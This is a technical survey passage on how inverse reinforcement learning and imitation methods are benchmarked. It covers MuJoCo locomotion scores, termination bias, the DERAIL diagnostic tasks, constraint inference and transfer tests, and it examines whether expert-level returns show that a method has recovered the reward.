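### From expert to score

The usual protocol has five steps:

1. Train an expert on the true reward. Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. Later experts mostly come from soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that makes better use of experience by learning from old trajectories as well as new ones.
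2. Record between 1 and 50 of the expert's trajectories, each up to 1,000 steps long. Some testers then keep only every 20th step.
3. Hide the reward, and give the learner the recordings and access to the simulator.
4. Let the learner alternate between adjusting its reward and training its policy on that reward, often for a million steps or more.
5. Run the resulting policy and report its average return under the true reward.

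The last step differs from the one in Objectworld, where the tester plans from scratch with the learned reward. In a locomotion test, the tester scores the policy trained alongside the reward. Because that policy learned from a long series of changing rewards, it can score well even if the final reward is useless for training a new policy.

### GAIL, AIRL and a table with no room at the top

When Ho and Ermon introduced GAIL in 2016, it matched the expert on these tasks with few demonstrations, while behavioural cloning did not. But GAIL needed about three million steps in the simulator, according to *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022). It also doesn't produce a usable reward, and the IRL methods that do had not yet worked on tasks this complex.

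Fu and colleagues set out to close that gap with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Like GAIL, it trains a policy against a discriminator, but AIRL prescribes the discriminator's form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)).

Here f is a learned function, and π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy chooses action a in state s. The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π. The −log π term encourages some randomness, so f serves as the reward.

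Suppose training succeeds and the policy becomes identical to the expert's. The discriminator then outputs 0.5 everywhere, which is what makes GAIL's useless as a reward. In AIRL, an output of 0.5 means that exp f = π, so

f(s, a) = log π(a | s).

This function still ranks the actions in each state, and a new policy could learn from it. But it ranks them by how likely the expert is to take them, which makes it the expert's policy in another form. Fu and colleagues point out that such a reward has the dynamics of the training environment built into it. They also designed a version whose reward depends only on the state, to separate the expert's goal from how its body moves.

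For the benchmark, Fu and colleagues gave each method 50 demonstrations and averaged the results over five runs. Besides Ant and HalfCheetah, they used Pendulum, in which the agent must swing a pole upright and hold it there, and Swimmer, a chain of links that moves through a fluid. GAN-GCL, an earlier design that they were the first to implement, uses a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories.

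| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL reaches 0.89 on Ant and AIRL 0.82. GAIL is also slightly ahead on Swimmer, while AIRL is ahead on Pendulum and on HalfCheetah, where it beats the expert. Fu and colleagues call the difference between the two methods negligible and see "little room for improvement" on any of the tasks. They also describe the experiment as, in a sense, "testing on the training set", because the demonstrations come from the same environment in which the learner is tested. They ran it that way to match the earlier work on GAIL.

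The AIRL row comes from the version whose reward depends on both states and actions, since transfer was not the aim here. By the argument above, that version ideally produces a copy of the expert's policy. The state-only version, which Fu and colleagues prefer when the reward has to transfer, did worse on all four tasks and earned less than half as much on HalfCheetah. One reason may be that the true reward penalizes large torques, which a function of the state alone can't do. A researcher who used this table to choose between the two versions would pick the one whose reward is less likely to transfer.

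### How far copying gets

Behavioural cloning did badly in the GAIL experiments but better in later tests. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) introduced ValueDICE, which tries to match how often the expert visits each state-action pair, and tested it on GAIL's original demonstrations. With ten trajectories, behavioural cloning also matched the expert. With very few, it usually failed, while ValueDICE did not.

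Li and colleagues examined that remaining advantage by training ValueDICE and behavioural cloning on a single complete trajectory, without access to the simulator. Behavioural cloning did well early in training and then got worse, a sign that it was overfitting its small dataset. When they added weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, cloning nearly matched the expert, as ValueDICE did. ValueDICE already included a comparable penalty and did poorly when they removed it. Its apparent advantage therefore came largely from a penalty that cloning had lacked.

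There is also a theoretical reason to expect the two to perform alike. A learner that can't act in the simulator gets no information about states outside the recording, so it can only copy the expert's actions in the states it has seen. Li and colleagues proved that, in small, finite MDPs with one trajectory, the best solution for a method closely related to ValueDICE is exactly the policy that behavioural cloning finds.

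It is more surprising that one trajectory is enough, because the usual argument against cloning is that its errors compound. In a finite MDP with |S| states, episodes of H steps and m demonstrations, the bound on the return lost to these errors grows like |S|H²/m. If the transitions are deterministic, it grows only like |S|H/m, because a policy that starts where the expert started and repeats the expert's actions will pass through the same states. The MuJoCo bodies have continuous states, so the formulas don't strictly apply, but the same reasoning does. Their physics is almost deterministic and their starting positions vary little (in Hopper, each coordinate starts within 0.005 of a fixed value), so a clone can nearly retrace the whole recorded run.

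HalfCheetah can even run without adjusting its joints to how its body moves. A short program on GitHub, *Minimal implementation to solve the HalfCheetah env using open-loop oscillators*, simply moves them in regular cycles.

Thinning the data by deleting 19 out of every 20 steps removes this advantage. A trajectory of 1,000 steps shrinks to 50, and the clone has no data on what the expert did in between. Ten thinned trajectories contain only half as many steps as one complete trajectory, but they cover more varied situations, and a method with access to the simulator can fill the gaps by trial and error. Li and colleagues point out that the early comparisons, including GAIL's, used data thinned in this way, which explains much of cloning's poor reputation on these tasks. Thinning also hurt ValueDICE, which failed with ten thinned trajectories even when it could use the simulator. An improved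 descendant of GAIL still worked with the same number.

A broader comparison came from Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2023), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*. They had noticed that nearly every paper on imitation learning used its own experts, which made the published scores hard to compare. They rebuilt six methods on top of SAC and added behavioural cloning. All seven received the same complete public demonstrations and the same tuning budget of 30 trials for each number of trajectories. These are the returns of cloning and GAIL:

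| Trajectories | Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cloning | 588 | 52 | 701 | 909 |
| 5 | GAIL | 5,439 | 11,239 | 3,518 | 5,110 |
| 10 | Cloning | 2,179 | 184 | 1,139 | 4,688 |
| 10 | GAIL | 5,368 | 11,571 | 3,581 | 5,042 |
| 25 | Cloning | 4,698 | 5,551 | 3,272 | 4,956 |
| 25 | GAIL | 5,558 | 11,392 | 3,468 | 5,056 |

GAIL does as well with five trajectories as with 25, so we learn nothing more about it by adding data. Behavioral cloning improves steadily with more data, and with 25 trajectories it reaches 98% of GAIL's return on Walker2d, 94% on Hopper and 85% on Ant, but only 49% on HalfCheetah.

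This is hard to reconcile with the finding that cloning needs only one trajectory, but the experiments differ in at least three ways, any of which could explain the gap. Li and colleagues used demonstrations from older experts, which may have moved in ways that are easier to copy. Their clone output a single action rather than a distribution over actions, and they found that learning the distribution's spread in the same network clearly hurt performance. Finally, Arulkumaran and Lillrank had to find one setting for four tasks, and Li and colleagues did not. Arulkumaran and Lillrank picked the settings that did best on each method's worst task, which they acknowledge is not ideal for any single task. The evidence supports only the claim that cloning can match the best methods on these tasks with a good implementation and enough complete demonstrations, where the number needed is somewhere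 between one and more than 25.

The specialised methods did not all pass either. Two besides GAIL did well with 25 trajectories, but the other three scored close to zero on most tasks, and Arulkumaran and Lillrank could not fix them despite considerable effort. The original versions of these three methods had worked in an early version of their code, so the two researchers suspect that switching to an algorithm that reuses old experience caused the failures.

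The tuning procedure used the true return to choose the learner's settings, though the learner never saw the true reward. A researcher with recordings of real people would not have the true return, so even the tuned scores are weak evidence of how well these methods would do without it.

### One trajectory per task

Recent papers make the test harder by giving the learner less data. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used a single expert trajectory of 1,000 steps for each locomotion task. Its method, PIRO, addresses a weakness of adversarial training, in which the reward and the policy keep changing in response to each other and may never stabilize.

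PIRO alternates between two updates. SAC first improves the policy for the current reward, r_old. The algorithm then looks for a new reward r that makes this quantity as large as possible:

J(π_E, r) − J(π_old, r) − μ‖r − r_old‖.

J(π, r) is the expected return of policy π under reward r, including a bonus for randomness. π_E is the expert's policy, and π_old is the learner's. The first two terms favour a reward under which the expert does better than the learner. The third penalises large changes to the reward, and the algorithm adjusts μ to keep the changes near a target size. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a strong enough penalty and perfect policy training, no round can make the expert's demonstrations less likely under the learner's policy. The practical algorithm only approximates those conditions.

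They compared PIRO with 12 other methods over five runs. The table shows some of the results. ML-IRL is an earlier method that, like PIRO, learns an explicit reward without a discriminator.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,633 | 1,034 | 3,536 | 14 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 384 | 4,158 | 73 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 221 | 1,299 | 2,251 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
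| Ant | 5,926 | 1,632 | 997 | 991 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 418 | 508 | 281 | 5,573 | 5,955 |

PIRO beats the expert on four of the five tasks and reaches 93% of the expert's return on Hopper. ML-IRL reaches at least 87% on all five. None of the other 11 methods comes close to the expert on every task, so the tasks can still separate methods when demonstrations are this scarce.

It is less clear how much of the separation is due to the methods. Chen and colleagues mostly kept the baselines' original settings and standardised only the batch sizes and the amount of training. GAIL scored 997 on Ant in their tests but 5,439 in Arulkumaran and Lillrank's comparison, where it had five trajectories and tuned settings. Some of the low scores may be due to settings that do not suit a single trajectory.

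Under Ant's reward formula, an ant that stands still for a whole episode earns 1,000 from its survival bonus. GAIL, AIRL and three other methods in the comparison all scored between 920 and 1,000 on Ant, as we would expect if they had learned to stay upright and hardly move. On a scale from random to expert, these scores would look like partial success at running. Some learned rewards encourage survival just by being positive, and locomotion scores can easily hide this termination bias.

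The bonus matters even more in Humanoid. If the expert stayed up for all 1,000 steps, 5,000 of its 5,501 points came from not falling, and a humanoid that stood still would have scored 91% of the expert's return. PIRO's total is only 8% higher than the expert's, but at least 955 of its points came from walking, compared with about 501 for the expert. The control cost is too small to explain the difference, so PIRO's humanoid must have walked faster than the expert.

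PIRO may have recovered the preference for speed behind the demonstrations and optimized it further than the expert did. The return can't confirm this, because a reward for some other feature of the expert's gait might also have produced a faster walk.

### What a score near the expert's can show

Chen and colleagues present these returns as results on both reward recovery and policy imitation. The returns are direct evidence of imitation, but they are evidence of recovery only if a method could not have earned them without finding the true reward.

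Several methods have passed these tests without learning a usable reward. GAIL matched AIRL on Fu and colleagues' benchmark, and behavioural cloning, which has no reward at all, came within 2% of GAIL on Walker2d. The clearest case is AdRIL, which also did well in Arulkumaran and Lillrank's comparison. Its reward depends only on where a step came from. It is positive for the expert's recorded steps, zero for steps from the learner's current policy and negative for steps from its earlier policies, so it reflects speed, balance and torque only through the expert's example. With 25 trajectories, AdRIL still earned 11,244 on HalfCheetah, against 11,392 for GAIL, and did slightly better than GAIL on Hopper.

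If methods with and without a usable reward earn the same return, the return can't measure reward recovery. AIRL and PIRO may still have recovered the reward, since a learner that had found the true reward exactly would also score near the expert, just as a good mimic would. Fu and colleagues saw a large difference between GAIL and AIRL only when they changed the environment after learning, for example by disabling two of the ant's legs. To compare a learned reward with the true one directly, Chen and colleagues used a 7×7 grid.

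A low score doesn't necessarily mean the learned reward is bad either, since the policy training may be at fault. The learned reward doesn't always help identify the cause. Arulkumaran and Lillrank expected it to rise during a successful run, as the learner became more like the expert, but it rose in their failed runs too.

The locomotion tasks do measure other abilities that an IRL method needs, such as scaling to many dimensions and unknown dynamics, which was one of the two questions behind the AIRL experiments. With the same amount of training, GAN-GCL failed on everything but Pendulum, because a discriminator that judges whole trajectories easily overfits. AIRL's success was also evidence against a common belief that learning a reward first is less efficient than imitating directly. The Objectworld experiments could not have shown this, because their learners knew the transition probabilities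 and could plan exactly.

The tasks are also useful for comparing how steadily methods learn and how much simulation and computing time they need, even when several reach the expert's level. PIRO's returns rose more steadily than ML-IRL's on nearly every task, as one would hope from a method that limits changes to the reward. On HalfCheetah, PIRO ended with a higher return than the improved version of GAIL that had coped with thinned data, but it needed more simulator steps. PIRO also took 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL.

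The tasks have become a less demanding test of scaling. The Farama Foundation notes that algorithms such as SAC can now solve even the most complex of them when given the true reward, so the policy training inside an IRL method is less of an obstacle than it was in 2016. Chen and colleagues' comparison includes harder tasks, in which an ant must navigate a maze. PIRO outperformed the other methods on these tasks but earned only 35% of the expert's return in the medium-sized maze.

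Li and colleagues recommend benchmarks with random transitions and more varied starting positions, so that a learner can't succeed by retracing a recorded run. These changes would make the tests harder for behavioural cloning and might produce clearer differences between the leading methods' scores again. The tests still wouldn't measure reward recovery, because a method such as GAIL can train in the simulator until it handles the randomness, without recovering a reward.

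## What do small diagnostic tasks expose that locomotion scores hide?

Hopper and Walker2d episodes end as soon as the body falls. An agent trained on any reward that is positive everywhere will learn to stay up, because it collects nothing after a fall. The standard locomotion reward includes a bonus for every upright step, so this agent will score well above a random policy without using any demonstrations. Researchers have isolated this fault and several others in tasks with as few as three states, and have rebuilt the locomotion tasks so that every episode has the same length.

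### How the end of an episode leaks the reward

Adding a constant to the reward can change which behavior is best when episodes can end, because the agent then compares continuing with stopping. Reinforcement learning treats a finished episode as an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave and where the reward is always zero. A designer who writes a reward by hand can take that zero into account. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that GAIL and AIRL keep the zero while they learn the rewards of all the other states. The resulting termination bias gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode if the learned rewards are mostly positive, or to end it if they are mostly negative, regardless of what the expert did.

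The sign often comes from the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. Let D be the estimated probability that a step came from the expert.

- −log(1 − D), a common choice in GAIL, is never negative, so it favours long episodes.
- log D, another choice, is never positive, so it favours short ones.
- AIRL's log D − log(1 − D) can have either sign. Early in training it is mostly negative, because the discriminator easily tells an untrained policy from an expert, and agents often learn to finish quickly instead of imitating.

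Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. Another policy moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half the steps in both trajectories, so a well-trained discriminator outputs 1/2 for it. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the detour's, so the output is 2/3. The move back never appears in the demonstrations, so the output is 0. Under −log(1 − D), with natural logarithms, the three moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are

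expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78,

detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 ≈ 2.44.

The detour beats the expert under a reward that the algorithm learned from the expert.

In Hopper the same bias helps. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information from the demonstrations. Its return was still about 1,000, a third of the expert's and more than behavioural cloning achieved. A hopper that balances on the spot for a whole episode earns about the same, so the agent had probably learned to do little else.

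The bias had the opposite effect on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block in as few steps as possible. The agent failed completely when given 600 human demonstrations and the positive reward.

Their remedy is to have the discriminator learn a reward for the absorbing state that represents the end of an episode, as it does for any other state. They add a flag to the state to mark it. If the expert tends to reach the end and the learner does not, that reward goes up. With this change, the agent quickly learned the arm tasks. But the absorbing state looks the same however the episode ended, because all its other inputs are zero. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) notes that this can hinder learning in tasks with several endings, only some of which count as success.

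Even after the bias is corrected, the end of an episode still reveals information about the true reward, because the tester chose when episodes end with that reward in mind. The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward and imitation learning algorithms, gives two common examples, CartPole and MountainCar. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole and the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, the agent drives out of a valley and the episode ends at the top. A learner can solve either task by finding only whether the reward is positive or negative. According to the documentation, the 2018 correction only lets all algorithms exploit this information equally.

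By default, the library blocks GAIL and AIRL training on tasks whose episodes vary in length. Its documentation allows exceptions where the condition for ending an episode is trivial and the goal is complex, such as a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube without falling over. Hopper does not fit that exception well, since running forward is not much more complex than staying up. Researchers still use variable-length tasks. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares methods on CartPole, MountainCar, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and in their standard form all of these except HalfCheetah can end early.

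### One fault at a time

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) turned the three-state example into a test and added others to form the first suite of diagnostic tasks for reward and imitation learning. They followed three rules. Each task should test one ability or one known fault, so that a low score identifies the problem (isolation). It should be as simple as possible, so that it runs quickly and works with many kinds of algorithm (parsimony). The suite should cover a broad range of abilities (coverage). They compare the tasks to unit tests, which are short checks of single parts of a program.

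Each algorithm ran with 15 random seeds for 500,000 steps, and the imitation and IRL methods also received 500,000 steps of optimal demonstrations. Scores are scaled so that a random policy's return is 0 and the expert's is 1. In the tasks with a finite set of states, the expected return was computed exactly. Scarce data and unlucky test episodes are therefore poor explanations for a failure here, though they are common explanations in locomotion.

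In EarlyTerm, every action from state 0 leads to state 1, where the agent can go back or move to a terminal state. An episode lasts at most ten steps. Every state gives a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. An agent that goes back and forth until time runs out gets a total of 10 in EarlyTerm+ and −10 in EarlyTerm−, while one that terminates at the first opportunity gets 2 and −2.

Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL. The ones from imitation and from Stable Baselines, a reinforcement learning library, matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random in EarlyTerm−. The one from Fu's published code did the reverse. Papers call all three GAIL. On Hopper or Walker2d, the first two, which favour survival, would have an advantage unrelated to the demonstrations, which a researcher could mistake for better imitation.

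A method can get a perfect score in EarlyTerm even if it learns nothing about the reward. Freire and colleagues also tested deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (DRLHP), which learns a reward from comparisons between short pieces of behaviour. The code they used compares only pieces of equal length, which all have the same true return in EarlyTerm. The reward model therefore stayed at its random starting values, and some runs matched the expert by chance.

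**RiskyPath.** The agent starts in state 0 and visits five states per episode. The safe action takes it to state 1 and then to the goal, where it stays and collects 1 per step. The risky action takes it straight to the goal half the time and otherwise to a trap that pays −100 per step. The safe route earns 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The gamble earns 4 or −400, which averages −198. (The paper's appendix gives different transitions, under which the gamble would be harmless.)

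MaxEnt fails this task. It weights each trajectory by the exponential of its total reward, usually multiplied by the chance that the dynamics produce it. Under the true reward, the winning gamble has a weight of ½e⁴ ≈ 27, the direct safe route has a weight of e³ ≈ 20, and the losing gamble has a weight near zero. The model therefore assigns more probability to winning gambles than to direct safe routes and almost none to losing gambles, as if the expert could choose the gamble's outcome. Since the expert always takes the safe route, the true reward fits the demonstrations poorly, and MaxEnt infers a different one.

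Maximum causal entropy IRL does well on RiskyPath because it makes the probability of each *action* depend on its expected return, which is roughly 3 for the safe action and −198 for the gamble. The noisy expert that Levine and colleagues used in Objectworld chooses actions the same way. The other IRL and imitation algorithms in the comparison also avoid the problem, because they evaluate single steps rather than whole trajectories. MuJoCo physics is almost deterministic, so a locomotion score could hardly have revealed this fault.

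**InitShift** is a tree with two levels of choices between left and right. The four leaves have rewards of +1, −1, −1 and +2, from left to right. The expert starts at the root and always goes right twice, reaching the +2 leaf. The learner starts one level down on the left, where it can reach only the first two leaves, neither of which appears in the demonstrations.

Every method that learns from demonstrations failed, because the data don't distinguish the two leaves. Any algorithm would need an extra assumption to succeed. Methods whose reward depends on the action did worse than random because they had learned that going right is good, much like the direction reward in the five-cell corridor. Methods with a state-only reward stayed close to random. DRLHP succeeded because it received comparisons between trajectories from the learner's own part of the tree.

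A state-only reward can be the riskier choice. In LargestSum, the agent sees 50 numbers and must report which half has the larger sum. The true reward depends on its answer, so state-only versions of AIRL and DRLHP did badly. Behavioural cloning matched the expert there and came close to the expert in NoisyObs, where the agent must find the centre of a 5×5 grid and ignore 20 random numbers in its input. But it scored close to random when it had to follow a parabola with continuous movements or sort a list of four numbers.

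The suite can also help a developer repair an algorithm. In Branching, the agent must make ten correct binary choices in a row to get any reward, so a random policy succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. Demonstrations show the whole path, but DRLHP has to find it by exploring before anyone can compare it with a worse one. Freire and colleagues suspected that DRLHP explores too little and tried three changes. Taking 10% random actions while collecting the trajectories for comparison gave the most stable results. A bonus for unfamiliar states also helped in Branching but hurt performance in two tasks with large state spaces, probably because the agent explored too much.

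Freire and colleagues left most settings at their defaults and did not tune any algorithm. This matters little for EarlyTerm, RiskyPath and InitShift, where the failures follow from a formula or from missing information. But on tasks such as Parabola, where one implementation of AIRL came close to the expert and another did worse than random, better settings might have closed the gap.

### Locomotion with episodes of fixed length

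The DERAIL tasks are part of seals, a suite that also contains "renovated" versions of standard benchmarks. According to its documentation, a renovated environment should have no side channels that reveal the reward, such as the end of an episode, and its observations should include everything needed to compute the reward.

Gymnasium's Hopper ends an episode early if the hopper falls, because `terminate_when_unhealthy` is on by default. The seals version removes this early ending, so a hopper that falls spends the rest of the episode on the ground. Adding a constant to the learned reward then adds the same amount to every trajectory's total, so a reward no longer encourages the agent to stay up just by being positive everywhere. For tasks such as MountainCar, seals' *Utilities* include a wrapper that shows the agent a fixed observation once the original episode would have ended.

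The observations also include the body's position, which the standard versions leave out. The true reward increases with the distance covered during a step, and the learner can compute that distance exactly from two successive positions instead of approximating it from the speed.

In *imitation* (2022), Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues tested the algorithms in their library of the same name on five of these tasks. The library's *Benchmark Summary* gives results for newer versions of the same tasks, over ten runs each. The table puts both sets of results on the same 0-to-1 scale as the DERAIL scores.

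| Task | AIRL, 2022 paper | AIRL, newer tasks | GAIL, newer tasks | Cloning, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.09 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Swimmer | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Walker2d | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

A method that does well on small tasks with a handful of states can evidently still fail on a body with eight motors. The library's AIRL was one of the best performers on DERAIL, with high returns on most tasks and little variation between runs. In the 2022 scores, two years later, it was close to random on Ant and well short of the expert on Walker2d, though the code may have changed in between. Gleave and colleagues note that the original AIRL experiments used a custom Ant and did not include Walker2d, so AIRL may not work well on these two environments.

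AIRL's near-perfect score on the newer Ant doesn't settle the question, because its score on HalfCheetah fell over the same period. The experts also changed. The benchmark's scores imply that the newer Hopper expert has a return of about 203, which agrees with the trained agent on Hugging Face's *ppo-seals-Hopper-v1* page. The expert in the 2022 paper had a return of 2,631. Standing still earns about 1,000, so the newer expert probably spends most of the episode on the ground. AIRL's 0.92 on Hopper means it copied this behaviour fairly well. The expert may be this weak because reinforcement learning is harder without early endings, as the agent wastes more training time in hopeless positions.

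Removing the leak makes the comparison fairer, but behavioural cloning still has a higher average than AIRL, so these returns remain a measure of imitation.

### Planted constraints

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the learner the true reward and instead hides a constraint that the expert obeys. The learner needs the reward because many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour. For example, a driver who never exceeds 40 metres per second may be obeying a limit or may dislike going faster.

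Five of the tasks from Liu and colleagues are MuJoCo tasks modified to include a boundary that the body must not cross. In three of them, HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker, the body moves backwards more easily than forwards and the modified reward increases with distance, so an agent that isn't given the constraint tends to cross the boundary behind it. Two more tasks use recorded motorway traffic. One limits the car's speed to 40 metres per second, and the other requires it to stay 20 metres from other cars. Liu and colleagues checked that the constraints matter by showing that agents that weren't given them broke them and got more reward than agents that were.

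They score a method by its violation rate, the share of trajectories that break the true constraint, and by its feasible reward, the reward the agent collects before any violation. Reporting only one would mislead. In the Walker task, a method modelled on GAIL never broke the constraint but earned a feasible reward of only 28. A maximum entropy method broke it in 19% of runs and earned 127. The benchmark's own method, which learns a probability distribution over possible constraints, broke it in 7% of runs and earned 93. No method did best on every task, and in the Swimmer task all four broke the constraint in at least 42% of runs.

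Liu and colleagues also made the demonstrations worse by having the expert take random actions, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of its trajectories contained a violation. The learners' violation rates rose with the share of bad demonstrations. The maximum entropy method performed best, but it too did much worse at 80%.

These scores have the same weakness as locomotion returns because they come from the policy the algorithm trains together with the constraint, in the same environment. *ILCL* (2025), which covers constraints on the order and timing of events, adds a stricter test. It trains new policies under the learned constraint in environments the learner hasn't seen, ten for one task and four for each of two others. An episode counts as a violation if the agent breaks the true constraint at any step.

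### Planted biases and separate test sets

Most of the tests so far use an expert who pursues the reward well. A gridworld benchmark from 2019, which *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reran with a new method, instead uses demonstrators with known flaws. Some look only a few steps ahead, some are too confident or not confident enough that their moves will succeed, and some discount the future inconsistently. Each grid has 14×14 cells, seven of which have a nonzero reward, and 20% noise in the movements. The score is the true return from planning with the learned reward, as a percentage of the return from planning with the true reward. This works like EVD, but it shows whether a method can recover the reward behind systematically flawed behaviour. The benchmark covers only the flaws that the experimenter thought of.

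*Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) focuses on the overlap between training and testing. Its environment, Labyrinth, generates mazes and checks that no maze appears in more than one of the training, evaluation and test sets. It also computes every route to the goal, so a tester can check whether each action was right as well as whether the agent arrived. If every maze starts at the lower left and ends at the upper right, an agent can do fairly well by mostly going up and right, but randomising the start and goal positions removes that shortcut.

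Labyrinth tests imitation rather than reward recovery. A researcher could use it for IRL, but the variant with ice floors would need care because its episodes end either when the agent reaches the goal or when it breaks through the ice. The 2018 correction for termination bias handles this mix of good and bad endings badly.

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem in FourRooms, a 19×19 grid in which every episode lasts 100 steps. The grid contains 48 objects in four colours, and the agent collects an object by entering its cell. The true reward is a weighted sum of four features, one for each colour, and the weights differ across eight tasks. Four tasks reward a single colour, and four reward a mixture. Unlike in Objectworld, the learner never receives these features. It sees only its own position and the objects in an 11×11 window around it, and must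 infer from the demonstrations that the reward depends on collecting objects.

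## Does changing the environment after learning reveal the reward?

When its surroundings change, an agent that has only copied the expert's movements will repeat them even if they no longer work, while an agent with the right reward can find new movements that do. In a transfer test, the tester therefore learns a reward in one environment, changes the environment, trains a new policy there on the learned reward, and scores that policy by the true reward. Objectworld already does this by testing on new maps. For simulated bodies, several later papers reuse the maze and ant from Fu and colleagues' tests of AIRL.

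### How a reward can depend on the old environment

Fu and colleagues give an example with three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent returns to S from either one. The true reward is +1 for each return from A and −1 for each return from B, so the best policy is to alternate between S and A.

Moving each reward one step earlier gives a second reward function, in which taking a in S earns +1, taking b earns −1, and returning earns nothing. With no discounting, this change is reward shaping with a potential of 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S. Both reward functions explain the expert equally well, and more demonstrations in this environment can't distinguish them.

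Suppose the tester then swaps the actions, so that a leads to B and b leads to A. An agent with the true reward switches to b. An agent with the other reward still gets +1 for a, so it keeps choosing a, ends up in B, and loses true reward every time.

This failure comes from attaching the shaping bonus to the action, not from shaping alone, because the reward then encodes where each action used to lead. If the learned reward had computed the shaping term from the state the agent reaches, action a would now earn −1 and the agent would choose b. AIRL's unrestricted version is an extreme case, since its ideal reward is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities.

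### When a state-only reward must be the true one

Fu and colleagues therefore let the learned reward depend only on the state. They split the function inside AIRL's discriminator into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the reward and h is a learned potential. During training, h can absorb the shaping that the discriminator needs to match the expert. The tester then discards h and trains new policies on g.

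The argument that g will be the true reward runs as follows. Suppose the true reward r depends only on the state, and a state-only reward r′ explains a noisy expert perfectly, including how often the expert makes each mistake. The long-run value of each action under r′ can then differ from its value under r only by an amount u(s) that is the same for every action in state s. If each action has a single possible outcome s′, it follows that

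r′(s) = r(s) + γu(s′) − u(s).

Neither reward depends on the action, so u(s′) can't depend on it either. All the states the agent can reach from s in one step must therefore have the same u. If these equalities link all the states, u is constant, and r′ equals r plus a constant.

Fu and colleagues call this linking condition decomposability, and the five-cell corridor satisfies it. The agent can reach cells 2 and 4 from cell 3, so these two cells have the same u. Likewise, cell 2 links cells 1 and 3, and cell 4 links cells 3 and 5. From cell 1, the agent can push against the wall and stay there, or step east to cell 2. This links cells 1 and 2, which joins the odd cells to the even ones.

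A ring of six cells with no walls fails the condition, because every step moves between an odd cell and an even one. Let u be 0 in odd cells and 1 in even ones, with a discount factor of 0.9. The learned reward is then 0.9 too high in every odd cell and 1 too low in every even cell. This doesn't affect the agent's decisions on the ring, where it has to alternate between odd and even cells. But suppose the goal is in cell 6, with a true reward of 1 per step, and a new environment lets the agent stand still. The learned reward is 0 in cell 6 and 0.9 in the odd cells, so the agent stays in an odd cell instead of at the goal.

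The argument also depends on deterministic dynamics. If an action has several possible outcomes, only the average of u over those outcomes has to be the same for every action. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-state example in which the agent can never leave states 1 and 3, while state 2 leads to each of the three with equal probability. All three states count as linked, yet u can vary between them. Randomness is often harmless, though, because when each state offers several actions with different outcomes, the averages are unlikely to all agree unless u is constant.

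Zhang and colleagues propose a different condition, that P − I has rank n − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states. They concede that nobody can check this when the dynamics are unknown. The condition also seems too weak, because the six-cell ring satisfies it whenever the expert sometimes steps in each direction, and the reward on the ring is still ambiguous.

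Two further assumptions are easy to overlook. The first is that the learner matches the expert's mistakes as well as its best actions. In the corridor, a reward equal to the cell number depends only on the state and also makes east the best action everywhere, so only a noisy expert's mistakes can rule it out. The second is that the agent can't change the length of an episode. If it can, a reward that is off by a constant can change which actions are best.

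The largest restriction is that the true reward must depend on the state alone. The standard Ant reward also depends on the action, through its control cost, so the theorem guarantees nothing about g in that case. At best, g can approximate the part of the reward that depends on the state.

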